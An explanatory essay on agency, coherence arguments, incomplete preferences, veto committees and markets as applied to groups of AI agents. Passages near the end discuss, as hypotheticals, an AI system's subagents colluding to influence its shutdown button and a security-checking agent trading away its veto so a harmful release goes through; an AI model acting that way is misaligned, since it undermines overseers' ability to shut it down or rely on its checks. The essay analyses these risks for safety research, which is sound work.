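# Agency and natural abstractions in multi-agent and decentralised AI systems

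## What it means for a system of many parts to be an agent or to share concepts

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions that serve a goal. By this definition a person is an agent, but a rock is not. In current AI, "agent" usually means a program that lets a large language model (a neural network trained on text) work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Companies increasingly run these programs in groups, where one plans, several write code and another checks the result.

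Two bodies of theory bear on what engineers can infer about a group of AI programs from knowing what each program pursues and what concepts it uses. Theorems about agency give conditions under which a system behaves as if it pursued a single goal. Theorems about natural abstraction give conditions under which different minds must share a concept. Most of these theorems are about single systems, pairs of reasoners or markets, so anyone applying them to a group of AI programs has to check the assumptions again.

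Much of that checking depends on who controls the parts. Some teams have a single controller, a program or company that assigns the tasks, reads the messages and can replace any member. A group of peers has no controller, and its members share a task and decide what to do by discussion, vote or veto. Agents with different owners may not even share a task. For example, a buyer's purchasing program and a seller's pricing program deal with each other only because each owner expects to gain. Peers and trading agents often form a decentralised system, in which no single party controls or sees all the parts.

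The controlled team looks like the easy case, since the controller's goal is an obvious candidate for the team's goal. The other systems may have no candidate. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) applies a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a collection counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict it. A corporation passes this test, and a crowd in a shopping mall probably fails it. Kulveit concedes that he cannot satisfactorily explain the difference.

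A comment under his essay gives a small example in which the parts pass a test of this sort and the whole fails. Two players can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. A choice counts as purposeful if some belief and some scoring of the outcomes would make it the single best choice. The first player's toss is purposeful, because she may want to match the other player and believe that he will somehow counter any fixed choice. Heads or tails would then never match, while a toss would match half the time. The same reasoning works for the second player. But their joint choice produces each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so its score is the average of the four results' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Choosing the best result directly would always do at least as well, so the joint choice is not purposeful.

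### Utility functions and money pumps

The "scoring of the outcomes" in that example is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or values them equally, and transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the values of language models, calls preferences with both properties coherent. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same agent as 1, 20 and 300.

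John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices among gambles maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Besides completeness and transitivity, these are independence and continuity. Independence means that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same chance of Z. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset it. If the utilities of three outcomes are 0, 6 and 10, an agent that satisfies the axioms takes the 6 for certain over a fair coin flip between 0 and 10, because the flip has an expected utility of only 5.

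The usual argument for expecting any agent to satisfy the axioms is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts and that leaves it with strictly less than it started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. He holds an offer of A. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He approves of every trade and ends up back at A with $60 less. No utility function fits his preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

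If he knows all three offers in advance, he can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. He would pay for A at the end, so agreeing to the second swap would leave him with A minus some money. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C. Gustafsson answers this objection by rearranging the offers. The dean now begins by proposing that the academic pay a small fee and keep A. If he refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses that, C. A third refusal leaves him with A for free. At the last offer he would take C over A. Knowing this, he would take B at the second offer, because he prefers B to C. Looking ahead therefore leaves him to choose between B and A minus the fee at the first offer, and he pays the fee.

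This is a strong case against preferences that run in a circle, but a weaker one against incomplete preferences, under which some pairs of options are neither ranked nor valued equally. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* gives the example of a career as a clarinettist and a career in law, where someone may be unwilling to judge either at least as good as the other. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes this from valuing the options equally by asking whether a slight improvement to one would decide the choice. An agent that values two pots of ten dollars equally will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar.

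In the money pump for such an agent, the agent swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the same egg minus a dollar. Both swaps are consistent with its preferences, so it may lose a dollar for nothing, but neither swap is required. Thornley describes a policy that avoids this loss, under which the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. He shows that an agent can follow this policy without acting against its preferences if it foresees its offers and its strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson had already rejected this kind of reasoning. He argues that the original egg is gone by the second swap, so this sunk cost shouldn't affect the choice, and that the mistake lies in the first swap.

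Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions, since Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will be like. Thornley's view seems to me the better prediction about machines, because a program can easily keep and consult a record of the options it has turned down, whether or not doing so is rational.

That matters for coherence arguments, which AI safety researchers have used for years. These arguments say roughly that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser, that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue such strategies, and that they will therefore act as expected-utility maximisers. A dominated strategy does worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. The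 von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, is about them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness as well.

Developers could easily miss incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data used to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two alternatives and could not answer that the two were incomparable.

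### Goals in behaviour and goals inside the system

An agent following Thornley's policy and an agent that has come to prefer the album look the same to an observer, because both refuse the cheaper egg. Whether they differ depends on what it means to have a goal. On a behavioural account, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts what the system does, while on a structural account, something inside the system has to represent the goal and guide the system's actions.

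Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both. Their running example comes from a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse in a maze is directed at cheese to the degree that assuming it is trying to reach the cheese predicts its turns. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so wandering looks the same as determined pursuit. Different goals may also predict the same path, such as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. A second mouse adds to the difficulty because each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the standard methods of solving such games need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

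They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well the observer's chosen model fits the system. The examples don't require so strong a conclusion, since moving the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand would distinguish between several of the rival goals. The two-mice problem is the serious one for systems of many parts.

Another objection to behavioural accounts is that they are circular. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, then behaviour becomes the definition of agency, and a system that imitates an agent well counts as one. Accounts that look at a system's organisation avoid this problem. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as seven capacities that a system can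 have in varying degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about its options, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light has these capacities only to a low degree. They add that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried both approaches on one system. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when the researchers left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17%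 of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with that map. The two kinds of evidence can therefore support each other, at least for one agent in a static environment.

The behavioural account is the easier one to apply to a group, because the group's goal may not be represented inside any single member, where a probe could find it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a causal account of group agency.

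### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Calling a system an agent compresses its description, because a few words about goals replace an account of every part. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, explains in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that this observation led him to study abstraction.

Wentworth started with bacteria and financial markets. *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking the concentration around it. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps swimming; otherwise, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical reactions, and Wentworth could find no way to derive the goals from the equations. He also looked for a utility function in efficient markets, because nobody can pump money out of them and coherence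 arguments suggested that they should therefore have one. Instead, he found a result in economics that even an ideal market need not have a utility function. In both cases people found it useful to talk about an agent, but nobody could derive the agent from the parts. The physics doesn't even include a boundary between an agent and its environment. He concluded that he first needed a theory of what makes a summary good.

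The hypothesis that came out of this makes two claims. The first, about the world, is that for most systems the information that matters far away is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers capture it. "Far away" here means separated by many intermediate causes, not necessarily by physical distance. A water bottle contains about 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Noise wipes out nearly everything else before it can affect anything distant. The second claim, about minds, is that many different kinds of mind, whether shaped by evolution or training, will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the concepts humans use.

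If both parts hold, researchers can hope to find familiar concepts inside neural networks. Programs from different developers might also be able to exchange information without a prearranged set of definitions, though that is a further step. Wentworth supports the hypothesis by pointing to how babies learn words. There are so many ways of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that learning the right one by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million examples. A baby needs only one or two, so it must already be inclined towards certain concepts.

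The second part is much less certain. Wentworth notes that a system could scramble all information on the way in, unscramble it on the way out and still behave optimally, so good performance alone doesn't guarantee shared concepts. He expects the need for robustness to favour them, since strategies that still work after small changes in the data should rely on natural summaries. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the work of the Oxford researcher Jakob Foerster, who worries that programs that train only with copies of themselves settle on arbitrary private codes, rather like the dance of honeybees. In 2022 Wentworth had theorems about which information survives at a distance, but his mathematics did not yet address which minds would end up using it.

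### Counting information in bits

Results in this area usually concern a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes but that explains what people do observe. To state how well it does so, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss whose result is certain has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

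A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are visible, and the identity of the coin is the latent variable. At first, the second toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the first toss is heads, the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which coin it is leaves about 0.47 bits. Once the coin is known, the first toss adds no information about the second, because the tosses are related only through the coin. Someone who has seen only one toss still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was. The theorems about natural latents, which are latent variables that two different reasoners can be forced to share, set limits on this kind of remaining uncertainty.

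### Two ways for a guarantee to fail

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold. In the coin example, knowing the coin makes the first toss irrelevant only if the tosses don't influence each other. If the person tossing copies the first result whenever she can, the calculation is still valid but doesn't describe her tosses. The money pump against incomplete preferences likewise fails if an agent keeps track of what it has refused, because this violates one of the argument's assumptions.

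The other failure is harder to spot, because the theorem applies and its conclusion is true, but the conclusion isn't about the property researchers wanted. Theorems about the wrong measure also tend to need a lot of assumptions to prove very little. Wentworth gives the example of modularity, the tendency of organisms and neural networks to divide into semi-separate parts. Researchers usually measure it by counting connections, but he suspects that what matters is how information flows between the parts.

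Utility functions can be uninformative in a similar way. The professor with circular preferences could insist that "A, after having turned down B" is a different outcome from plain A. With enough such distinctions, his preferences are no longer circular and a utility function fits them perfectly. Gustafsson restricts these distinctions because, without some limit, any sequence of choices counts as rational. An engineer who knows only that a group of programs has a utility function, with no limit on what counts as an outcome, cannot predict what the group will do next. Even with a sensible limit, the function may reward the wrong thing, as when a purchasing program with fully coherent preferences for printer ink is safe from every money pump but bankrupts its owner by buying ink.

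## A committee in which every member has a veto

Some groups of AI programs act only when every member agrees. A coding team, for instance, might merge a change only if the program that wrote it, the one that tests it and the one that checks its security all approve. Such a group may have no utility function even if each member has one. In 2019 Wentworth argued that any system whose preferences never run in a circle, even if they are incomplete, behaves like a committee of utility maximisers who must all agree.

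His example is a pizza eater who prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either one alone. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, the eater keeps whichever is already on the plate, whereas someone who valued them equally would swap freely. The eater accepts only swaps that improve the pizza, so no series of accepted swaps leads back to the starting pizza. Two people would accept and refuse exactly the same swaps if one cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and either could veto a change.

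Each pizza can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per committee member, where the position along each axis is that member's utility. Plain cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1), and the pizza with both toppings at (1, 1). The committee prefers one pizza to another if it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. A single axis isn't enough, because it would have to rank one topping above the other or treat them as equal. The order dimension is the smallest number of axes that can represent the preferences, and so the smallest number of members the committee can have. An agent that is never torn between two options has an order dimension of 1, and its single axis is its utility function. If the eater also likes olives, and more toppings are always better, there are eight possible pizzas and the committee needs three members. A finite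 committee is always enough for a finite list of options, but an infinite list may require an infinite committee.

The 2019 argument covers only deterministic preferences, meaning preferences among outcomes that are certain. Wentworth conjectured that a similar result holds under uncertainty, with members who each maximise expected utility, but he didn't prove it. AI programs rarely know exactly what an action will bring about. A coding team that approves a change can't be sure whether the program will work or break, and the argument doesn't show what kind of committee could represent the team's choices.

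### The contract between members

Wentworth originally thought that a committee in which every member has a veto could go on indefinitely without a utility function. He had markets in mind, where trade alone doesn't merge the traders into one agent. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw this conclusion because the earlier model let members trade but not sign contracts. They argue that members can usually gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that the group then has a single utility function.

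In another pizza example, John and David (the two authors) have to share a pizza. Offers of other toppings arrive at random, and the pair accept a new topping only if both prefer it to the one they have.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The result depends on the order of the offers. If they start with cheese and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they end up with anchovy, but if pepperoni is offered first, they end up with pepperoni.

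Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. Preferences are strongly incomplete if the system prefers B to A but has no preference between A and some third option C, and none between B and C. No utility function fits such preferences. If "no preference" meant equal value, anchovy would have the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni needs a higher number than mushroom. Three options from the previous section also fit this pattern: the Fabergé egg, the same egg plus a dollar, and the wedding album.

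If the preferences contain no such trio, a utility function exists. The options can be sorted into sets so that the system has no preference between any two options in the same set. Suppose it prefers x, in one set, to y, in another. It must also have a preference between x and every other option in y's set, or x, y and that option would form a strongly incomplete trio. It must prefer x, because if it preferred the other option to x, it would also prefer that option to y, and it has no preference within a set. Repeating this step shows that the system prefers everything in the first set to everything in the second. The sets can then be numbered from worst to best, and each option's utility is its set's number. By this standard, the pizza eater of 2019 has a utility function, with 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both, provided that swaps between equals need some small incentive.

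Under the contract, John promises before any offers arrive not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then rank all five toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. John will sometimes get anchovy when he could have kept mushroom, and David will sometimes get pepperoni when he could have kept anchovy. If the two outcomes are equally common, the overall effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want.

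### How much John and David gain

Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate the gain, so the figures that follow are not theirs. Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings, which makes 25 possible pairs of offers.

| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1/25 | 1/25 |
| Mushroom | 4/25 | 3/25 |
| Pepperoni | 6/25 | 7/25 |
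| Anchovy | 5/25 | 5/25 |
| Sausage | 9/25 | 9/25 |
| David's expected utility | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| John's expected utility | 2.68 | 2.72 |

Only two of the 25 pairs end differently. Mushroom followed by anchovy now ends in anchovy, so David gains 2 and John loses 1. Anchovy followed by pepperoni now ends in pepperoni, so John gains 2 and David loses 1. Each has a net gain of 1 over the 25 pairs, an average of 0.04 per pair.

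The two kinds of swap don't always balance. If opportunities to swap away from anchovy come up much more often than opportunities to swap to it, David loses by the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign, one random draw decides whether John gives up his veto, and another decides whether David gives up his. Raising John's probability of giving up his veto makes anchovy more common, and raising David's makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities should leave the total amount of anchovy unchanged.

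The case with three offers instead of two shows why this is needed. Without a contract, the pair end up with anchovy with probability 21/125. If both always give up their vetoes, this falls to 19/125. If John always gives up his and David gives up his with probability 7/9, it returns to exactly 21/125. Compared with having no contract, the probability of mushroom then falls from 13/125 to 7/125, the probability of pepperoni rises from 29/125 to 35/125, and each man's expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.072.

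The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose the pair start with mushroom and again receive two offers. Without a contract they never reach anchovy, because John vetoes it from mushroom and their combined tastes rule it out from pepperoni and sausage, so David's veto over leaving anchovy doesn't matter to John. With the contract, they end with anchovy instead of mushroom in 5 of the 25 cases. David's expected utility rises from 2.36 to 2.76, but John's falls from 3.00 to 2.80, so John won't sign. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of accepting anchovy makes John worse off.

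The preferences are just as strongly incomplete as before, so strong incompleteness alone can't guarantee an improvement. The proof fails because it assumes that if David gives up his veto and John keeps his, anchovy must become less common than it was originally, which is impossible when the original amount is zero. The general claim needs the further assumption that the group would sometimes reach the disputed option without any contract.

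Even where the contract does help, an outsider can't tell from the group's choices how many members signed it. Suppose a third person joins John and David and ranks the toppings, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, sausage. This person approves every swap that the other two both approve, so the third veto never makes a difference. The order dimension is still 2, because it is the smallest number of members that could explain the group's choices.

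### Looking ahead instead of signing

Thornley objected that the argument counts against only one way of making decisions. John and David follow what Thornley calls a myopic veto rule, under which each member compares the new topping with the current one and ignores any later offers. He suggests a different rule, Caprice. An agent following it avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence would lead to an outcome that scores at least as high on each of its utility functions and higher on at least one.

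Under the policy in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent never settles for something worse than an option it turned down. Caprice also takes into account options the agent will have later. Suppose a single agent with the pair's combined preferences has mushroom and knows it can swap this for anchovy, then swap anchovy for pepperoni. Caprice rules out ending with mushroom, because the agent prefers pepperoni and can get it. The agent therefore accepts the anchovy, and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni without forming a preference between the two.

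If the agent doesn't know that the pepperoni is coming, it may keep the mushroom and miss out. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent isn't aware of having made a mistake, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He concludes that the contract argument works mainly when a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, and points out that the designer could choose to leave those preferences incomplete. Bradley likewise argues in *Pick the sugar* that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over a series of decisions.

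Thornley's reply is convincing for a single agent but not for a real committee. Once John and David have the anchovy, David wants to keep it and will veto the pepperoni. John can see this coming, so he refuses the anchovy and they stay with mushroom. A single agent with the same incomplete preferences has no separate member with a reason to break the plan. The committee's plan fails because John looks ahead, and only a binding agreement can make it work. That agreement could be much narrower than Wentworth and Lorell's, though. It might cover only this sequence of swaps and leave every other veto in place.

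Wentworth replied to Thornley that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley's examples use small decision trees (diagrams of every choice an agent might face), and Wentworth suspects they work only because most trades have no chance of appearing in them. He also notes that the agents in these examples are merely indifferent to completing their preferences, rather than wanting to keep them incomplete. He expects this problem to matter much less in a larger world with many more trades.

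Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni after the agent accepts anchovy. Accepting then gives a gamble between ending with anchovy and having the choice of pepperoni, and the agent may have no preference between this gamble and keeping its mushroom. But a plan to accept the anchovy and take the pepperoni if it is offered looks better than keeping the mushroom, because the agent ends with something it prefers if the offer comes and something it doesn't consider worse if it doesn't. A principle that Bales, Cohen and Handfield call Strong Competitiveness, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, would require the agent to accept. Under this principle, if some actions are never worse than the alternatives, whatever happens, and others sometimes are, the agent must choose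 an action that is never worse. They regard the principle as plausible but defend only the weaker one that such an action is permissible.

Thornley rejects the stronger requirement because it produces circular preferences. The agent can't rank the egg against the album, even with a dollar added to or taken from either. Under the requirement, it must prefer the album for certain to a coin toss that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. It must also prefer that toss to the egg for certain, the egg to a second toss that gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails, and the second toss to the album. Such a requirement is a poor basis for saying that agents must become coherent, so Thornley has the better argument on this point. His reply still leaves the agent free to complete its preferences. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete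 Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines the related question of when an agent with incomplete preferences must prefer one gamble to another based on the probabilities of their outcomes.

### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the economist Sami Petersen made a formal case for incomplete preferences. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan. It may then choose any remaining plan that none of the other remaining plans beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule while reasoning backwards from the end of the decision tree is invulnerable, even under uncertainty. Its preferences needn't be complete or even transitive, as long as they contain no cycle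 with a strict preference in it.

The proofs put no limit on the size of the tree, so Petersen thinks they answer Wentworth's point about larger worlds, provided that a decision tree can represent the agent's situation. The proofs don't require the tree to be a correct picture of the world, only that the agent chooses well given what it believes. The journal *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

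An agent could be invulnerable and still come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the structure of its choices, though this part of the case is conceptual and not a theorem. He also proves a limit on trammelling when the agent faces choices it hadn't imagined, for trees without chance events. If these choices involve only outcomes it already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If they bring new outcomes, some gaps in its preferences may close, but others always remain. Suppose an agent can compare amounts of money and compare amounts of free time, but can't compare money with time. It may learn always to take the largest sum of money over a smaller one, but it could still choose either the largest sum or the most free time.

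Wentworth replied, in a comment on Petersen's article, that this just moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan at the outset, and from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that choosing an option once doesn't reveal a preference for it, because an agent offered the same options again might choose differently. His article had already used the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it chose the hay arbitrarily. Wentworth is right that the observer can treat the mule as preferring hay for the rest of that task, and Petersen is right that this doesn't predict what it will choose tomorrow.

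The disagreement has practical consequences because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Roughly, an agent with no preference between being shut down early and late won't spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth models this agent as two members with vetoes. One wants the button pressed and cares about what happens if it is, and the other wants it left alone and cares about what happens if it isn't. If these two can make a contract, the system may sometimes try to get the button pressed and sometimes try to prevent it, which the design was meant to avoid. Petersen responds that his results concern a single agent and don't need internal members. He grants that if engineers did build the agent out of separate members, collusion between them would be a major hurdle. Incomplete preferences that are stable in a single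 agent may therefore be unstable in a group.

### Which AI agents could make the contract

The contract argument assumes the members hold the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If John thinks nobody will ever offer pepperoni after anchovy, he expects to lose 1/25 and gain nothing from the contract, so he refuses. Copies of one language model with the same information would probably make similar forecasts, but programs that have read different files or serve different owners may not. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members with different beliefs could use bets or insurance instead, but they don't work out how.

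The members must also keep to the contract when it goes against them. David has every reason to break his promise when the pepperoni arrives. A language-model agent that promises in a chat message to approve a later change can still reject it, because the message doesn't bind its vote. A contract becomes binding if the vote-counting software removes the veto when the parties sign. A controlled team can do this easily, since its controller sets the approval rules. A group of peers could do it only with shared software that no member can change on its own, and agents with different owners would need their owners, or the law, to enforce the contract.

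Bargaining can break down even when every member would gain from some contract. In the example with three offers, the randomised contract gives each man 3.072. Without the randomisation, David gets 3.056 and John gets 3.104. Both versions beat the 3.024 each man gets with no contract, but David prefers the randomised version and John prefers the other. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a breakdown at this stage would leave the preferences incomplete. Members may also hide what they want to get better terms, and negotiating takes time and computing power that could easily be worth more than a gain this small.

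Wentworth and Lorell point out that it is odd for John and David to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they thought ahead throughout, each would have to value a topping partly for what they might later swap it for, so mushroom might be valuable only because someone will exchange sausage for it. Those values change as time runs out or they learn something new, so the contract would have to specify a policy for the whole period instead of a fixed ranking. The simpler version makes most sense when a designer or a training process shapes short-sighted agents in advance.

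This description fits a controlled team better than any other group of AI agents. The controller can impose a complete ranking without waiting for the members to bargain, but that ranking will reflect what the controller wants and may not benefit every member. Peers with access to the same information may share beliefs, but they usually cannot bind one another to an agreement. Agents with different owners may have enforceable contracts, but they are the least likely to share beliefs or reveal what they would accept.

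Engineers sometimes add a veto to stop the group from pursuing a single goal regardless of the harm. For example, a coding team may be unable to release anything without its security checker's approval, however much the other members want to. If the checker can trade that approval for concessions elsewhere, it has a reason to do so according to the contract argument, and a harmful release may be impossible to undo. The veto is safer if the software doesn't let any member, including the checker, give it away.

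## A market of traders

John and David share one pizza, whereas the traders in a market each own something they can exchange. Wentworth's claim that even an ideal market need not have a utility function comes from economics. Economists usually ask whether a market has a representative agent, a single imagined utility maximiser whose choices match those of the whole market. If every market that resists exploitation had one, an observer could treat any such market as a single agent.

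Suppose some traders own peppers and mushrooms, and swap them until nobody wants to swap any more at the going price. The resulting division of goods is Pareto-optimal, according to a theorem recounted in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (Debreu, 1983). This means that no other division would make one trader better off without making another worse off. A merchant from outside then makes offers to the market as a whole. The traders accept an offer if they can divide the goods they would then own so that at least one of them gains and nobody loses.

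The merchant can't pump this market. If a series of accepted offers left it with fewer peppers and no more mushrooms, every trader would still be at least as well off as before. The traders could then have made the same division at the start and used the leftover peppers to make somebody better off, so the original division wouldn't have been Pareto-optimal. Debreu (1975) also notes in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* that no group of traders could all do better by leaving the market and redividing only the goods they originally brought.

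### Wealth as a hidden state

The following example is original. Alice, Bob and Carol have different utilities for p peppers and m mushrooms. The last column of the table gives the price at which each would neither buy nor sell a small piece of mushroom.

| Trader | Utility | Peppers | Mushrooms | Price in peppers per mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | p√m | 6 | 1 | p/2m = 3 |
| Bob | m√p | 3 | 2 | 2p/m = 3 |
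| Alice and Bob together | | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Carol | pm | 9 | 3 | p/m = 3 |

Alice and Bob make up one market, and Carol makes up another by herself. Each market owns 9 peppers and 3 mushrooms and has a price of 3 peppers per mushroom. The merchant offers each market 9.5 peppers for 1.5 mushrooms. Carol's utility would rise from 27 to 18.5 × 1.5 = 27.75, so she accepts. She would accept anything over 9 peppers for 1.5 mushrooms.

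If they accepted the offer, Alice and Bob would have 18.5 peppers and 1.5 mushrooms to divide. With 1.5 mushrooms, they need at least 19.2 peppers to keep both of them as well off as before. At that minimum, Alice gets about 10.3 peppers and 0.34 mushrooms, and Bob gets about 8.9 peppers and 1.16 mushrooms. They therefore refuse the offer, and would refuse any offer of less than about 10.2 peppers.

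If Carol joined Alice and Bob's market but owned nothing there, and Alice and Bob joined Carol's market but owned nothing there, the answers wouldn't change. The two markets would then have the same members and differ only in who owns what. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state, an internal condition that affects what the market does but doesn't show in its price or totals.

A hidden state doesn't rule out a single agent, since a person's choices may depend on things an observer can't see. But Alice and Bob also do something that no utility maximiser would do. Suppose Alice starts instead with 12⅓ peppers and half a mushroom, and Bob with 6⅙ peppers and one mushroom, for a total of 18.5 peppers and 1.5 mushrooms. The merchant offers 1.5 mushrooms for 9 peppers, which would leave them with 9.5 peppers and 3 mushrooms. With 3 mushrooms, they would need about 9.8 peppers to keep both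 as well off as they are now, so they refuse.

Alice and Bob therefore won't move from 9 peppers and 3 mushrooms to 18.5 peppers and 1.5 mushrooms, and they won't move back even with an extra half a pepper. This is the strong incompleteness that Wentworth and Lorell describe, and it persists even though the two can freely redivide everything they own.

### The dialogue between Soares and Wentworth

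In a public debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wentworth argued that markets aren't agents. He argued it again the next morning with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later combined the two conversations into a written dialogue. In it, Wentworth separates two properties that coherence arguments tend to treat as one. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. For example, a trader who refuses both to swap a mushroom for a pepper and to swap a pepper for two mushrooms isn't strongly efficient, because making both swaps would leave the trader with an extra mushroom. Wentworth claims that competition forces markets to be weakly efficient but doesn't force them to be strongly efficient.

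The dialogue supports this with a numerical example that contains a mistake. Alice and Bob have the same tastes as in the table above, written with logarithms, and the price is again 3 peppers per mushroom. But the dialogue differentiates the logarithms wrongly, so it gives Alice 1.5 times as many peppers as mushrooms and Bob 6 times as many, when Alice should have 6 times as many and Bob 1.5. With the published holdings, Alice would sell a mushroom for anything over 0.75 peppers and Bob would pay up to 12, so they would trade with each other and the market isn't in equilibrium. The merchant in the dialogue offers only 2.5 peppers per mushroom, which any market in equilibrium at a price of 3 would refuse. The conclusion still holds, as the corrected example shows, but the published numbers don't support it.

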